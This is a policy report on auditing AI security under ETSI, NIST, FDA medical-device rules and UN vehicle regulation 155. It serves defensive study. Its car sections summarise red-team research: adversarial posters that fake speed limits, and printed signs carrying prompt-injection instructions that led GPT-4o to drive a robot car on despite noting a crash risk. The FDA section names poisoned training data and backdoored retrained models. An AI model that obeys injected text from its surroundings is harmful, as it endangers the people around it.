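
25 / 200 = 12.5%

### Continuous auditing, step by step

Software could check all 200 changes as they happen. ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for AI systems, which change through updates and retraining. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), also known as TS 104 008, sets out a method for automatic checks that continue for as long as the system is in use. For the system prompt of a companion chatbot, it could work like this:

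1. *Scoping.* The company gathers every requirement that applies to the chatbot into one document. Where requirements conflict, law takes priority over harmonised standards, which take priority over industry practice and company policy. One requirement here is that nobody may change the prompt without approval. EN 304 223 doesn't include that rule, so the company has to add it as its own policy.
2. *Operationalisation.* The company turns each requirement into something software can measure. In this case it counts the servers running a prompt whose hash isn't on the approved list. The company sets the limit at zero, justifies it, and decides to measure every five minutes. It also specifies how long it will keep the results. Interested parties, who might include customers, review the method before it starts.
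3. *Gathering evidence.* Software reads the hash of the prompt on every server.
4. *Analysis.* The software compares the count with the limit. If an employee changes the prompt at 3:15 a.m., the count is above zero by 3:20.
5. *Reporting.* The chatbot's status changes to non-compliant, and the report links to the hashes that prove it.
6. *Follow-up.* Staff restore the approved prompt, and the next measurement shows whether that worked.

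Checks can run both on a schedule and when something unusual happens, such as a security alert or a drop in the model's performance. A toy maker's system could also query check results from the company that supplies its language model, so that each company vouches for its own part.

The company can assess the results itself or let an outside body do so. A certification body could use them for what ETSI calls a "living certificate", which its software might renew or revoke as new data arrives.

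Checks every five minutes would have been far better than an annual visit for catching the May change to Grok. They would have caught the July failure only if they measured the instructions the model received, rather than the file where xAI kept its prompt.

The method has its own weaknesses. The audited company designs the measurements, runs them and supplies the evidence, even when outsiders assess the results. An employee who can alter the prompt may also be able to alter the list of approved hashes. An outside assessor could reduce this risk by keeping its own copy of the list and reading the hashes directly from the servers.

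Continuous auditing also favours requirements that a company can express as a number. Counting unapproved prompts is easy, but it is much harder to measure whether a company gave a frightened user useful help after an incident. ETSI's two worked examples are a support assistant that might leak personal data and a system that forecasts demand, neither of which could physically injure anyone.

The most serious weakness for users is that, under TS 104 008, the assessment leaves out any risk the company has accepted. Combined with provision 5.1.3-1.3, this means an operator could decide that a control costs too much, accept the danger to its users, and still receive good reports every time. TS 104 008 does require a named owner for each system's risks, so there is at least someone to question about that decision.

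### The objection that audits check paperwork

Critics of audits argue that a company can produce excellent documents and still run a dangerous system. An auditor can confirm that a threat analysis exists without noticing that it leaves out the most likely attack. The company usually pays for the audit and knows when the auditor is coming. The earlier cases support this view. Miko held a certificate from an approved privacy programme while its toy's replies to children were openly accessible, and xAI had a review process that someone bypassed.

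In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs and colleagues question whether several of the procedures the Act relies on are suitable for AI systems. They argue that procedures borrowed from older product laws don't adequately account for risks specific to AI.

Some weaknesses can't show up in a product test. If testers had attacked Grok on 13 May 2025, they would have found nothing wrong with its prompt. The danger was that an employee could change the prompt without approval. An auditor could have discovered this by checking who had access and how the company released changes.

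Auditors can also run tests rather than rely on documents alone. They can ask an employee to try to release an unapproved prompt on a copy of the system and see whether the software blocks it. They can pick an old version and time how long staff take to restore it.

This reply holds for good audits but not for every audit, and a certificate doesn't usually show how thoroughly the auditor checked. A buyer can ask what tests the auditor ran, as well as which documents they read. EN 304 223 could help by requiring independent testers, so that every auditor could compare an outsider's attack results with the company's own account.

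### American guidance and the Illinois audits

The US standards agency NIST has two similar projects, but neither yet gives auditors a finished list of requirements. On 16 December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of one, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first overlaps much with the ETSI standard. The profile follows NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which describes outcomes companies should aim for and largely lets them choose the controls. The consultation on the draft closed in January 2026, and NIST planned to publish a fuller draft later that year.

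The other project is more technical. SP 800-53 is NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls, which US federal agencies use to protect their systems. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them for a particular situation. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned overlays, covering AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The project took its present name in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

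The finished overlays could be easier to audit against than the ETSI standard, because they are meant to guide implementation and will cover specific parts of a system, such as model weights and configuration settings. But by late October 2026 the project page offered only a concept paper and an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, so EN 304 223 is more useful to a company that wants its chatbot audited now.

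All of this guidance is voluntary, but Illinois will require audits of some companies starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes a new state law, SB 315, as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. A small toy maker that builds on another company's model would not be covered, even though it writes the toy's system prompt and stores the children's conversations.

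## Medical devices: security review before sale in the United States

A company that wants to sell an internet-connected medical device in the United States has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines and medical devices, how it will keep the device secure. The law requires this, unlike the ETSI standard and the NIST projects, which are voluntary. The FDA can keep a device off the market if the maker doesn't meet the requirement.

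### What the law requires

Congress created the duty in December 2022 by adding section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and it took effect on 29 March 2023. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, applies to "cyber devices". A cyber device contains software installed or authorised by its maker, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly. Under its guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued on 3 February 2026, a device with a Bluetooth radio or a USB port counts as able to connect, even if the maker did not intend that use.

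The maker must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for working with outsiders who report them. It must also maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems, such as update servers, are secure. It must release patches for known unacceptable flaws on a regular schedule that it can justify, and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks, meaning an unacceptable residual risk of harm to patients.

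Finally, the maker must supply a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of all the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones. Many devices contain the same components, so one flaw can affect products from dozens of companies. With an SBOM, a hospital can search for the faulty component instead of waiting for each maker to say whether its product is affected. The FDA also recommends that the maker state when support for each component ends. But the list covers software, so it doesn't have to identify the data used to train an AI model.

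If a maker's evidence of security is inadequate, the FDA can refuse to let the device be sold. Most devices that need FDA review go through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its product is as safe and effective as one already on the market. In one FDA example, alarm software for a nursing station lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. The agency would ask for more evidence, and would probably reject the software if that evidence fell short. After sale, a company that fails to maintain the security processes or release the required patches commits a prohibited act, and the government can take it to court.

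The guidance itself isn't binding. It explains how a maker could satisfy the law, and DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance mandates no specific technical measures. A maker may use another method but must persuade the reviewers that it works just as well.

### The evidence the FDA recommends

Suppose a company makes an AI function that receives readings from a patient's glucose sensor over Bluetooth and suggests insulin doses on a phone. Under the guidance, its submission would include the following:

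| Evidence | Contents for the insulin function |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Ways to attack the sensor, phone and servers, from manufacture to disposal |
| Architecture views | Diagrams and explanations of how data, code and commands travel between them |
| Security risk assessment | A rating for each risk before and after controls, with the limit the company will accept |
| Security tests | Proof that the controls work, and reports from people who tried to break in |
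| Management plan | Who looks for new flaws, how often, and how patches reach patients' phones |

The device maker has to state the assumptions in its threat model. For devices used in hospitals, the FDA recommends assuming that an attacker already controls the network and can alter, block or replay messages. This assumption is demanding but sensible, because the maker does not control how a hospital runs its network.

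The FDA asks for at least four kinds of architecture view. One shows the whole system and its connections, and another follows an update from the company's server to the device. Others cover individual functions, such as dosing and alarms, where a security failure could hurt someone. A "multi-patient harm" view covers attacks on many devices at once. The FDA's example is a ward where all the bedside monitors restart at the same time and there aren't enough staff to watch all the patients. For the insulin function, the worst case might be an intruder on the company's server changing the advice to every user on the same night.

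The recommended tests include feeding the device malformed data, searching its code for built-in passwords, and penetration testing, in which testers try to find and exploit vulnerabilities. The penetration test report should state how independent the testers were, how long they worked and what they found. If an outside firm did the work, the FDA wants its original report and the maker's reasons for leaving any finding unfixed. This makes it harder for a maker to submit a flattering summary. Like the ETSI standard, the guidance sets no minimum number of attacks.

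The FDA also recommends that the company track what share of known vulnerabilities it has patched, how long each patch took, and how long each patch then took to reach the devices in use. The last figure matters because a patch protects patients only once it is installed on their devices.

### Exploitability instead of probability

For an ordinary fault, engineers estimate from past failures how often it will happen, and then how much harm it will do.

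Suppose the insulin function has a bug that garbles one glucose reading in a million. A sensor that sends a reading every five minutes sends 288 a day, so the average patient would meet the bug once in

1,000,000 / 288 ≈ 3,472 days

or about nine and a half years. A maker might reasonably accept that. But if an attacker works out what triggers the bug, they can garble all 288 readings in a day. The old failure rate gives no warning of this, because it came from a period when nobody was trying to cause the failure.

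The FDA says that device makers can't estimate the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling. They should instead rate exploitability, which is how easily and by what technical means an attacker could use a vulnerability. Exploitability tends to rise over a device's life as attack tools improve and knowledge spreads, so a maker should either assume the worst case from the start or justify a lower rating for the device's whole life. The FDA recommends designing out any vulnerability that is already on the US government's list of those that attackers are using.

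### Two equally exploitable flaws

Suppose the testers find two flaws in the insulin function. One lets a stranger within Bluetooth range download the patient's records, and the other lets the stranger alter the glucose readings. Neither attack needs a password, unusual conditions or any action by the patient.

Version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used method for rating software flaws, multiplies a constant by four factors. Here they stand for access from nearby, low complexity, no login and no action by the user:

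exploitability = 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 2.8

Both flaws have a CVSS exploitability score of 2.8 out of a possible 3.9. If one exposes all the records and the other gives full control of the readings, their overall CVSS scores are also the same, at 6.5 out of 10. CVSS gives a complete loss of confidentiality the same weight as a complete loss of integrity, so a maker that relied on it alone would have no reason to fix the flaw affecting the readings first.

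The difference appears when the maker passes each finding into its safety risk assessment, which covers harm to patients. The FDA recommends keeping the two assessments separate but connected, and asks makers to explain how they transfer risks from one to the other. For the altered readings, the transfer could go like this:

1. *The security finding.* A stranger can replace a true reading with a false one.
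2. *The device's response.* The patient's glucose is 100 mg/dL, which is also the target, and one unit of insulin lowers it by about 50 mg/dL. The attacker changes the reading to 300. A simple dosing rule would then suggest (300 − 100) / 50 = 4 units, when the correct dose is zero.
3. *The harm.* Four units would normally lower glucose by about 200 mg/dL, twice what the patient has. The patient could lose consciousness or die.
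4. *The rating.* The FDA's 2016 guidance on devices already in use compares exploitability with the severity of harm, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. A possible death combined with an easy attack makes this an uncontrolled risk, so the flaw has to be fixed before sale.

The FDA says that losing confidential health information, such as the exposed records, is generally not "a direct impact on safety and effectiveness". The maker may still have to fix the flaw under privacy law, and the rating would change if the records contained a password or key that gave access to the sensor. A patient whose employer learns of a diagnosis can suffer serious psychological harm, but the FDA's review mostly leaves this to other laws.

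To stop the second attack, the sensor could attach a message authentication code to each reading so that the phone can reject false ones. The FDA warns against using a checksum such as a CRC for this. A range check wouldn't help, because 300 is a plausible reading for someone with diabetes. Asking the patient to approve each dose is also weak protection, because the patient sees the same false reading.

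The new control then needs its own safety assessment. If an authentication fault makes the phone reject every reading, the patient gets no advice. The maker could have the phone sound an alarm and prompt the patient to do a finger-prick test.

### Threats specific to AI

The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025, including a part on cybersecurity. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* lists the threats it covers:

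| Threat | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Plant false examples, such as wrong insulin doses, in the training data |
| Model evasion | Give the model an adversarial example, such as an altered scan |
| Model inversion or stealing | Reconstruct private training data, or copy the model, by studying its outputs |
| Data leakage | Obtain sensitive data held by the system |
| Exploiting overfitting | Take advantage of a model that fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new patients |
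| Manipulating bias | Make the model less accurate for some groups of patients |
| Performance drift | Cause or exploit a gradual loss of accuracy |

The recommended controls include hashes that reveal changes to training data, checks on inputs, and monitoring of the model's performance after sale. A separate FDA-recognised report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation describes 15 types of threat to medical devices that use machine learning. Prompt injection isn't among the threats that Hogan Lovells names from either document. It matters mainly for generative AI, which few makers were submitting as a regulated device.

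The draft guidance was still not final on 2 October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). In the previous year's plan, the FDA put it on the B-list, for documents it would publish if resources allowed. It is now a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The final version may have a new title, because the agency has begun replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its documents, according to RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as ‘super intelligence’ going forward*.

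FDA reviewers are already acting on the draft before it is final. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes a "dramatic increase" in the agency's questions about topics such as data poisoning, even for products whose only connection is a USB port. The firm advises companies on these submissions, so it sees the questions first-hand but also gains business from concern about them. A maker that ignored the draft because it isn't binding would probably get many questions from the FDA.

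### Planned model updates and urgent fixes

Makers often want to retrain an AI model after sale, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the FDA. To avoid this, the maker can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The law firm Knobbe Martens explains that the plan describes the changes the maker will make and how it will assess them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is its final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices.

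The maker of the insulin function might plan to retrain the model twice a year on new glucose data. Its plan would specify the tests and the largest acceptable dosing error, including limits for children and other groups. If a retrained model passes, the maker can release it without another submission. The plan doesn't authorise the release of a model that fails or that also covers a new type of insulin.

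An urgent security fix is hard to describe in advance because nobody yet knows what the flaw will be. The FDA has long held that a change made only to strengthen security usually doesn't need a new submission. The maker can therefore repair the Bluetooth connection quickly, as section 524B requires for a critical flaw. The FDA says some security changes may still need a submission, such as new authentication or encryption algorithms.

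Fixing the model itself is harder. If the maker discovers poisoned training data, it has to retrain the model, which may change the doses suggested for every patient. The fix is then also a clinical change, and a rushed one could hurt more patients than the attack. If the approved plan doesn't cover the change, the maker could turn off the dose suggestions while the FDA reviews the new model. It could also restore an earlier version, if that doesn't bring back an old vulnerability.

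Planned updates can also carry an attack, because poisoned data could enter through routine retraining and a model with a backdoor might pass every test in the plan. Yet the 2026 guidance lists "a change to an algorithm" among changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity, provided the software's structure and connections stay the same. Makers can submit less security evidence for such changes. This is reasonable for a conventional formula, but a retrained model can acquire hidden behaviour even when the software around it stays the same. A better rule would require makers to submit evidence about the new training data whenever they retrain a model.

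### Recalls, safety notices and older devices

In the best-known American cases, researchers found a flaw before anyone was known to have used it against a patient.

| Year | Device | What an attacker could do | Patient harm known to the FDA at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 465,000 St. Jude Medical pacemakers | Change the pacing or drain the battery | None |
| 2019 | Older Medtronic MiniMed insulin pumps | Deliver too much insulin or stop delivery | None confirmed |
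| 2020 | Devices with Bluetooth chips affected by the SweynTooth flaws | Crash or freeze a device, or bypass its security | None confirmed |
| 2025 | Contec patient monitors | Control the monitor remotely and obtain patient data | None |

This record is reassuring but incomplete. An attack that gives a patient too much insulin may look like an ordinary dosing mistake, and many older devices don't keep the logs needed to detect an intruder.

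Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted care. The FDA cites WannaCry, ransomware that affected hospital systems and medical devices around the world in 2017, and a 2020 attack that forced a German hospital to send patients elsewhere. One woman died after her ambulance was diverted, but prosecutors couldn't show that the delay caused her death. The 2020 attack hit the hospital's computer systems, so better security in a pacemaker or pump would not have prevented it.

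Fixing a device can be dangerous too. The pacemaker patients had to visit a clinic for new firmware, and earlier updates suggested that about 0.003% of the devices would stop working completely. If all 465,000 patients had accepted the update, the expected number of failures would have been

465,000 × 0.00003 ≈ 14

Doctors therefore had to weigh a small but measurable risk from the update against an attack whose probability nobody could estimate.

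Medtronic couldn't adequately secure the older insulin pumps with an update, so it offered patients newer models. Section 524B would not have helped those patients, because it applies only when a maker submits a device for review. A device authorised before March 2023 can stay in use without an SBOM or a patching plan, unless the maker changes it in a way that requires a new submission. Under a note in the U.S. Code, the FDA kept its general powers over the safety of older devices, but it has to use them case by case. When a maker stops supporting a device, the FDA recommends warning users that the risk will grow, but a hospital that can't afford a replacement may keep using the device.

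### What the review can miss

The FDA judges a device's security mainly from documents that the maker writes or commissions, and it doesn't require the source code. Lying to the agency is a crime, but an honest maker can still overlook an attack, and reviewers may not notice the omission. Architecture views help because a reviewer can trace each path and ask why the threat model omits one. They help less if they also leave out a forgotten staff console like Bondu's. An independent team that attacked the finished product could find such a console, but the FDA recommends outside testers only "in some cases".

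The FDA never reviews many of the AI products that give health advice. A product is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. A general chatbot usually falls outside this definition even if people ask it about chest pain, so section 524B doesn't cover the attacks on chatbots' medical advice described earlier. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is also exempt, and this probably includes most companion and wellness apps. MedTech Dive reports that consumer tools based on generative AI are spreading, but that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

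The FDA is still deciding how to regulate generative AI in devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess the risks, review products before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Taylor reports that draft guidance on the subject is a priority for the coming year.

Other laws cover part of the gap. DLA Piper points to the Federal Trade Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule, which applies to health apps outside the main federal law on medical privacy. The rule may require a wellness app to tell users if an attacker copied their glucose diaries, but it may not require notice if the attacker only changed the numbers.

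## Cars: cybersecurity as a condition of approval under UN Regulation 155

In countries that apply UN Regulation 155, a carmaker needs two approvals before it can sell a new model. A public authority first audits and approves how the company manages cybersecurity, then decides whether to approve each type of vehicle.

### One check on the company and one on the car

The audit covers the company's cybersecurity management system, which is its processes and responsibilities for dealing with attacks. *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) requires the system to cover development, production and the years afterwards, until no vehicle of that type is left on the road. The maker must show how it finds and rates risks, tests its vehicles, manages its suppliers, and detects and responds to attacks. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for up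 to three years. It can check again at any time and withdraw the certificate. When a certificate expires, the authority has to reconsider the vehicle approvals that depend on it and may withdraw them.

To get a vehicle type approved, the manufacturer submits its risk assessment, the controls it chose and its test results. The approval authority, or a laboratory it has appointed, reads these documents and then tests a vehicle of that type. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer overlooked a threat on the regulation's list, left a risk without a proportionate control or tested too little.

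Testing a real car is a stronger check than the FDA's review, which consists mostly of reading documents. But the authority tests only a sample of the controls, concentrating on the risks that the maker rated high, so it is less likely to test the controls for a risk that the maker underrated.

### Software updates

UN Regulation 156 applies the same approach to software updates. An authority audits the maker's update process and issues a certificate, which also lasts three years, according to the certification company UL. The maker must protect updates from tampering and check beforehand whether an update changes anything an approval covers. If an update fails, the car must return to its earlier software or to a safe state. An identification number links the car's software to its approvals, so an inspector can tell whether the car is running an approved version.

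These rules also apply to a retrained driving model. Retraining may change how a car reads every sign without visibly changing the car. If the retraining affects approved behaviour, such as automated steering, the maker has to go back to the authority before sending the retrained model to customers.

### Dates and discontinued models

The UN forum that writes vehicle rules adopted Regulation 155 in June 2020, and it entered into force in January 2021, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. In the EU it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. It covers cars, vans, lorries, buses and trailers with electronics. The current text adds motorcycles and other light vehicles, with concessions for types first approved before July 2029. The regulation applies through a 1958 UN agreement whose members include the EU countries, the UK and Japan. The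 United States is not a member, and carmakers there certify their own vehicles.

Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because making it comply with Regulation 155 would have cost too much, according to CarSifu's *Porsche to stop sales of Macan in EU due to cybersecurity rules* (2023). In July 2024, S&P Global Mobility examined nine models that the press had linked to the regulation and confirmed the link for five: Porsche's Macan, Boxster and Cayman, and Audi's R8 and TT. It estimated that adapting an existing model could easily cost more than $1 million, even for a small car with few features. Porsche and Audi could continue selling these cars outside Europe.

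### A threat analysis for a false speed limit

Regulation 155 requires a risk assessment but doesn't prescribe a method. Many carmakers use ISO/SAE 21434, which Nassi and colleagues adapted to assess their attacks on Gemini. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* says that the regulation's requirements correspond closely to the standard.

Suppose a car adjusts its speed to the signs its camera sees. It is doing 120 km/h on a motorway when it passes a picture that people take for an advert but the driving model reads as a 5 km/h limit. The analysis resembles the one for the bedside assistant but has more formal steps:

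1. *Assets.* The maker has to protect the integrity of the speed limit that the model passes to the speed controller.
2. *Damage scenarios.* The car brakes hard and a lorry runs into it.
3. *Impact.* As with the Gemini attacks, the analysts grade safety separately from money, operation and privacy. A collision that could kill someone gets the top safety grade, severe.
4. *Attack paths.* One path is a poster beside the road, and another is a remote break-in to the car's internal network.
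5. *Feasibility.* They rate how hard each path is.
6. *Risk value.* They combine impact and feasibility into a number from 1 to 5.
7. *Treatment.* They decide whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (through insurance, for example) or accept it.

For feasibility, one of the standard's example methods adds up points for five kinds of effort. The scores below are illustrative.

| Effort | Poster | Remote break-in |
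|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 (up to a month) | 17 (up to six months) |
| Expertise | 6 (one expert) | 8 (several experts) |
| Knowledge of the car | 0 (public) | 7 (confidential) |
| Opportunity | 0 (unlimited) | 1 (easy) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 4 (specialised) |
| Total | 10 | 37 |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, and 25 or more means very low. The standard's example formula for the risk value is

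R = 1 + I × F

where I is 2 for a severe impact, and F is 2 for high feasibility and 0 for very low. The poster gets 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, the maximum, and the break-in gets 1 + 2 × 0 = 1, the minimum.

To reduce the risk from the poster, the maker could have the car compare each sign with a stored map and ignore a 5 km/h limit on a motorway. The attacker could still put up a more plausible false limit, such as 80 km/h. Slowing gently to 80 is less dangerous, so the analysts might rate the impact as moderate (I = 1), which would give a residual risk of 1 + 1 × 2 = 3. However, maps often lack temporary limits, and a car that relies too heavily on its map may drive past road workers at full speed. A stop function independent of the AI would help little, because the danger here is sudden braking.

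### How well the method fits machine learning

The method can rate a poster attack, but its feasibility score measures the attacker's effort, not how often the attack works. This omission matters less for attacks on networks and control units, because an attack that works on one unit will usually work on every identical one. A poster that fools a driving model may fail in the rain, from another lane or on another make of car. The score would be 10 whether the poster worked on nearly every passing car or on one in fifteen. The maker has to test the poster on the whole car to tell these cases apart, and test again whenever it retrains the model.

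Regulation 155's list of threats also comes from conventional computing. It covers servers, wireless connections, updates, stolen keys and malicious messages inside the car. The entries closest to a false road sign cover interference with sensors and tampering with what they measure, and the example given is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The list doesn't mention machine learning, poisoned training data or road signs. Many of the controls can't be applied to these threats. For example, a car can't check a painted sign for a digital signature, as it can with a message from another vehicle. The suggestion to compare data from several sources does apply.

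Makers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so they can't ignore false signs just because the list omits them. But an authority has to use its own judgement about unlisted threats, whereas it can easily check whether a maker has covered the listed ones. In September 2026 the UN working group responsible for the regulation invited its members to consider a general refresh of the list, according to minutes summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

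### Tests on production cars

Production cars are harder to fool than the sign-recognition models researchers have attacked in laboratories. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four 2023 and 2024 models from popular brands in the United States. They altered stop signs and 25 mph signs using three published methods meant to make a sign invisible to the car. They then drove each car towards the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park and checked whether its display showed them. The attacks failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. They worked every time for the other two, both involving the same car's recognition of stop signs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

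Part of the explanation may be that cars remember signs. The researchers showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. To make a false sign appear, it has to work only once. If the car has five independent chances to detect a sign and the attack works half the time at each, the success rates are

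hiding a real sign: 0.5^5 ≈ 3%

showing a false sign: 1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 97%

Successive camera images aren't independent, so the true gap would be smaller. But a memory that protects the car against hidden signs still makes it more vulnerable to false ones.

Production cars have since misread images as traffic signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art but are detected as signs by a model. They drove two production cars from leading brands past the pictures, ten times in each scenario. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a warning about children crossing in 97% of the runs. The researchers also showed volunteers images designed to be detected as stop signs, and only 21% said they saw a real sign.

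Neither team showed a production car braking or steering because of an altered sign. They judged success from the display, and Ma and colleagues tested braking only in a simulator, where the car stopped for a false stop sign in all ten runs. The difference between changing the display and changing how the car drives is important for the threat analysis, because a wrong number on a dashboard is a minor problem if the driver ignores it. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks fooled a detector more than 70% of the time without changing the complete driving system's behavior.

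Software that removes suspicious patches from the camera image is not yet a good defence. Ma and colleagues tested three such defences in the laboratory. The strictest cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the model then recognised only 4% of genuine signs. With the mildest, the model still recognised 97% of genuine signs, but the attack succeeded 83% of the time.

University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how repeated black-and-white stripes can also make a vehicle misjudge its distance from an obstacle. Checking the camera's distance estimate against radar or a laser scanner should help, since those sensors measure distance differently.

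### Driving models that read instructions

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words. This makes the systems vulnerable to indirect prompt injection from any readable text in the street.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested signs with written instructions. The attacker could query the model and knew the system prompt, but had no access to the vehicle. When they added signs to street scenes that had not been used to tune the attack, GPT-4o chose the attacker's action 81.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% without a sign. They also placed printed signs in front of a small robot car whose path was blocked. The table shows how often the model chose to drive on.

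| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign at the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one case GPT-4o noted that the car might crash, then told the car to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to fool because it is better at reading text. Both models are now old, and the test didn't involve a full-size car, so the percentages are weak evidence about vehicles on sale today. The reasoning error is more worrying, because a newer model with better vision could still make it.

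An attack can work without legible instructions. In *PhysPatch* (2025), specially designed visual patches changed the driving decisions of three vision-language models in 23.3% to 38.5% of cases.

Makers can't solve the problem by having the model ignore all text, because it must obey real road signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) shows this with edited street scenes. In one, an unprotected model turned right because of an advert. In another, it was instructed to go forward and drove past a "Road Closed" sign. The proposed defence checks whether text fits the rest of the scene before the model acts on it. It handled both scenes correctly, but a false "Road Closed" sign on a plausible street might still get past it.

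### ISO/PAS 8800 and the UN rules on automated driving

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which is more provisional than a full ISO standard. It supplements the industry's existing safety standards with methods for AI. Under it, the maker sets safety requirements for the model, specifies suitable data for training and testing, looks for situations the model handles badly and monitors it in use. The maker brings this work together in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

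The specification fills part of the gap in ISO/SAE 21434 by dealing directly with a model's errors. A maker following it might discover that its model misclassifies some adverts as speed limit signs, and retrain the model. But the specification mainly covers errors rather than attacks, so the maker also needs adversarial testing.

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum approved new rules for vehicles that drive themselves without a human ready to take over, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The version under the 1958 agreement, draft Regulation 185, is not yet in force. A United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The forum also approved a parallel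 text for countries outside the agreement, such as the United States, which would have to write it into national law.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the parallel text. A maker would have to run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor it after release. The maker would also need a safety case showing that the driving system can handle the entire driving task. This should make false signs harder to dismiss, since there may be no driver to notice that 5 km/h is absurd. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology". In September, the working group on cybersecurity was still reviewing the new regulation's security requirements, and a British proposal on remotely operated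 vehicles needed more work.

### Whether approval makes cars safer

The discontinued models are the clearest evidence that Regulation 155 changed what carmakers do. Companies gave up sales because they couldn't or wouldn't meet it, which rarely happens with voluntary standards. S&P Global Mobility reports that carmakers are redesigning their cars' electronics to comply and to update software more easily, though they have other reasons to do this, such as selling new features after purchase. None of this shows that fewer people get hurt. Wang and colleagues tested cars in the United States, where the regulation doesn't apply, so their results can't show whether it reduces injuries either.

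The maker's duties under the regulation continue after sale, which addresses critics' objection that approval fixes a car's controls at one moment while attacks keep improving. The maker must monitor vehicles on the road for attacks and new vulnerabilities and, where a response is needed, act within "a reasonable timeframe". At least once a year, it must report the results to the authority and confirm that its controls still work. It must also notify the authority of any change that affects the car's cybersecurity. If the reports or the response are inadequate, the authority can demand improvements or withdraw the company's certificate.

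These duties largely answer the objection for ordinary hacking, because a maker must keep monitoring a car after it is approved. Yearly reports are infrequent, though, and continuous auditing of the kind ETSI proposes would be faster. The duties work less well against false signs. An intruder in the car's network may leave traces in its logs, but a camera that misreads a poster records what looks like a normal speed limit. To notice the attack, the maker would have to compare readings from many cars with a map and investigate places where they disagree.

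The reports go to the authority, not the public. The regulation protects makers' confidential information, and authorities share approval documents with one another through a restricted database. Some authorities publish their methods, as Italy's Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili did in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022), but a buyer still can't see how a particular car performed. There is a good reason to withhold details of a flaw until the maker has fixed it, but withholding the result afterwards is harder to justify. Independent research doesn't always provide this information either. Wang and colleagues agreed with the companies not to reveal which car missed the stop signs, and Ma and colleagues didn't name the brands they tested.

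Secrecy can even be a problem between authorities, because one may certify a carmaker and another may approve its cars. Germany has proposed requiring the same authority to do both. Industry groups oppose this because carmakers might need several approvals of the same management system. They want authorities to be able to accept each other's certificates by agreement. Members discussed the proposal on 3 September 2026 but did not reach consensus.

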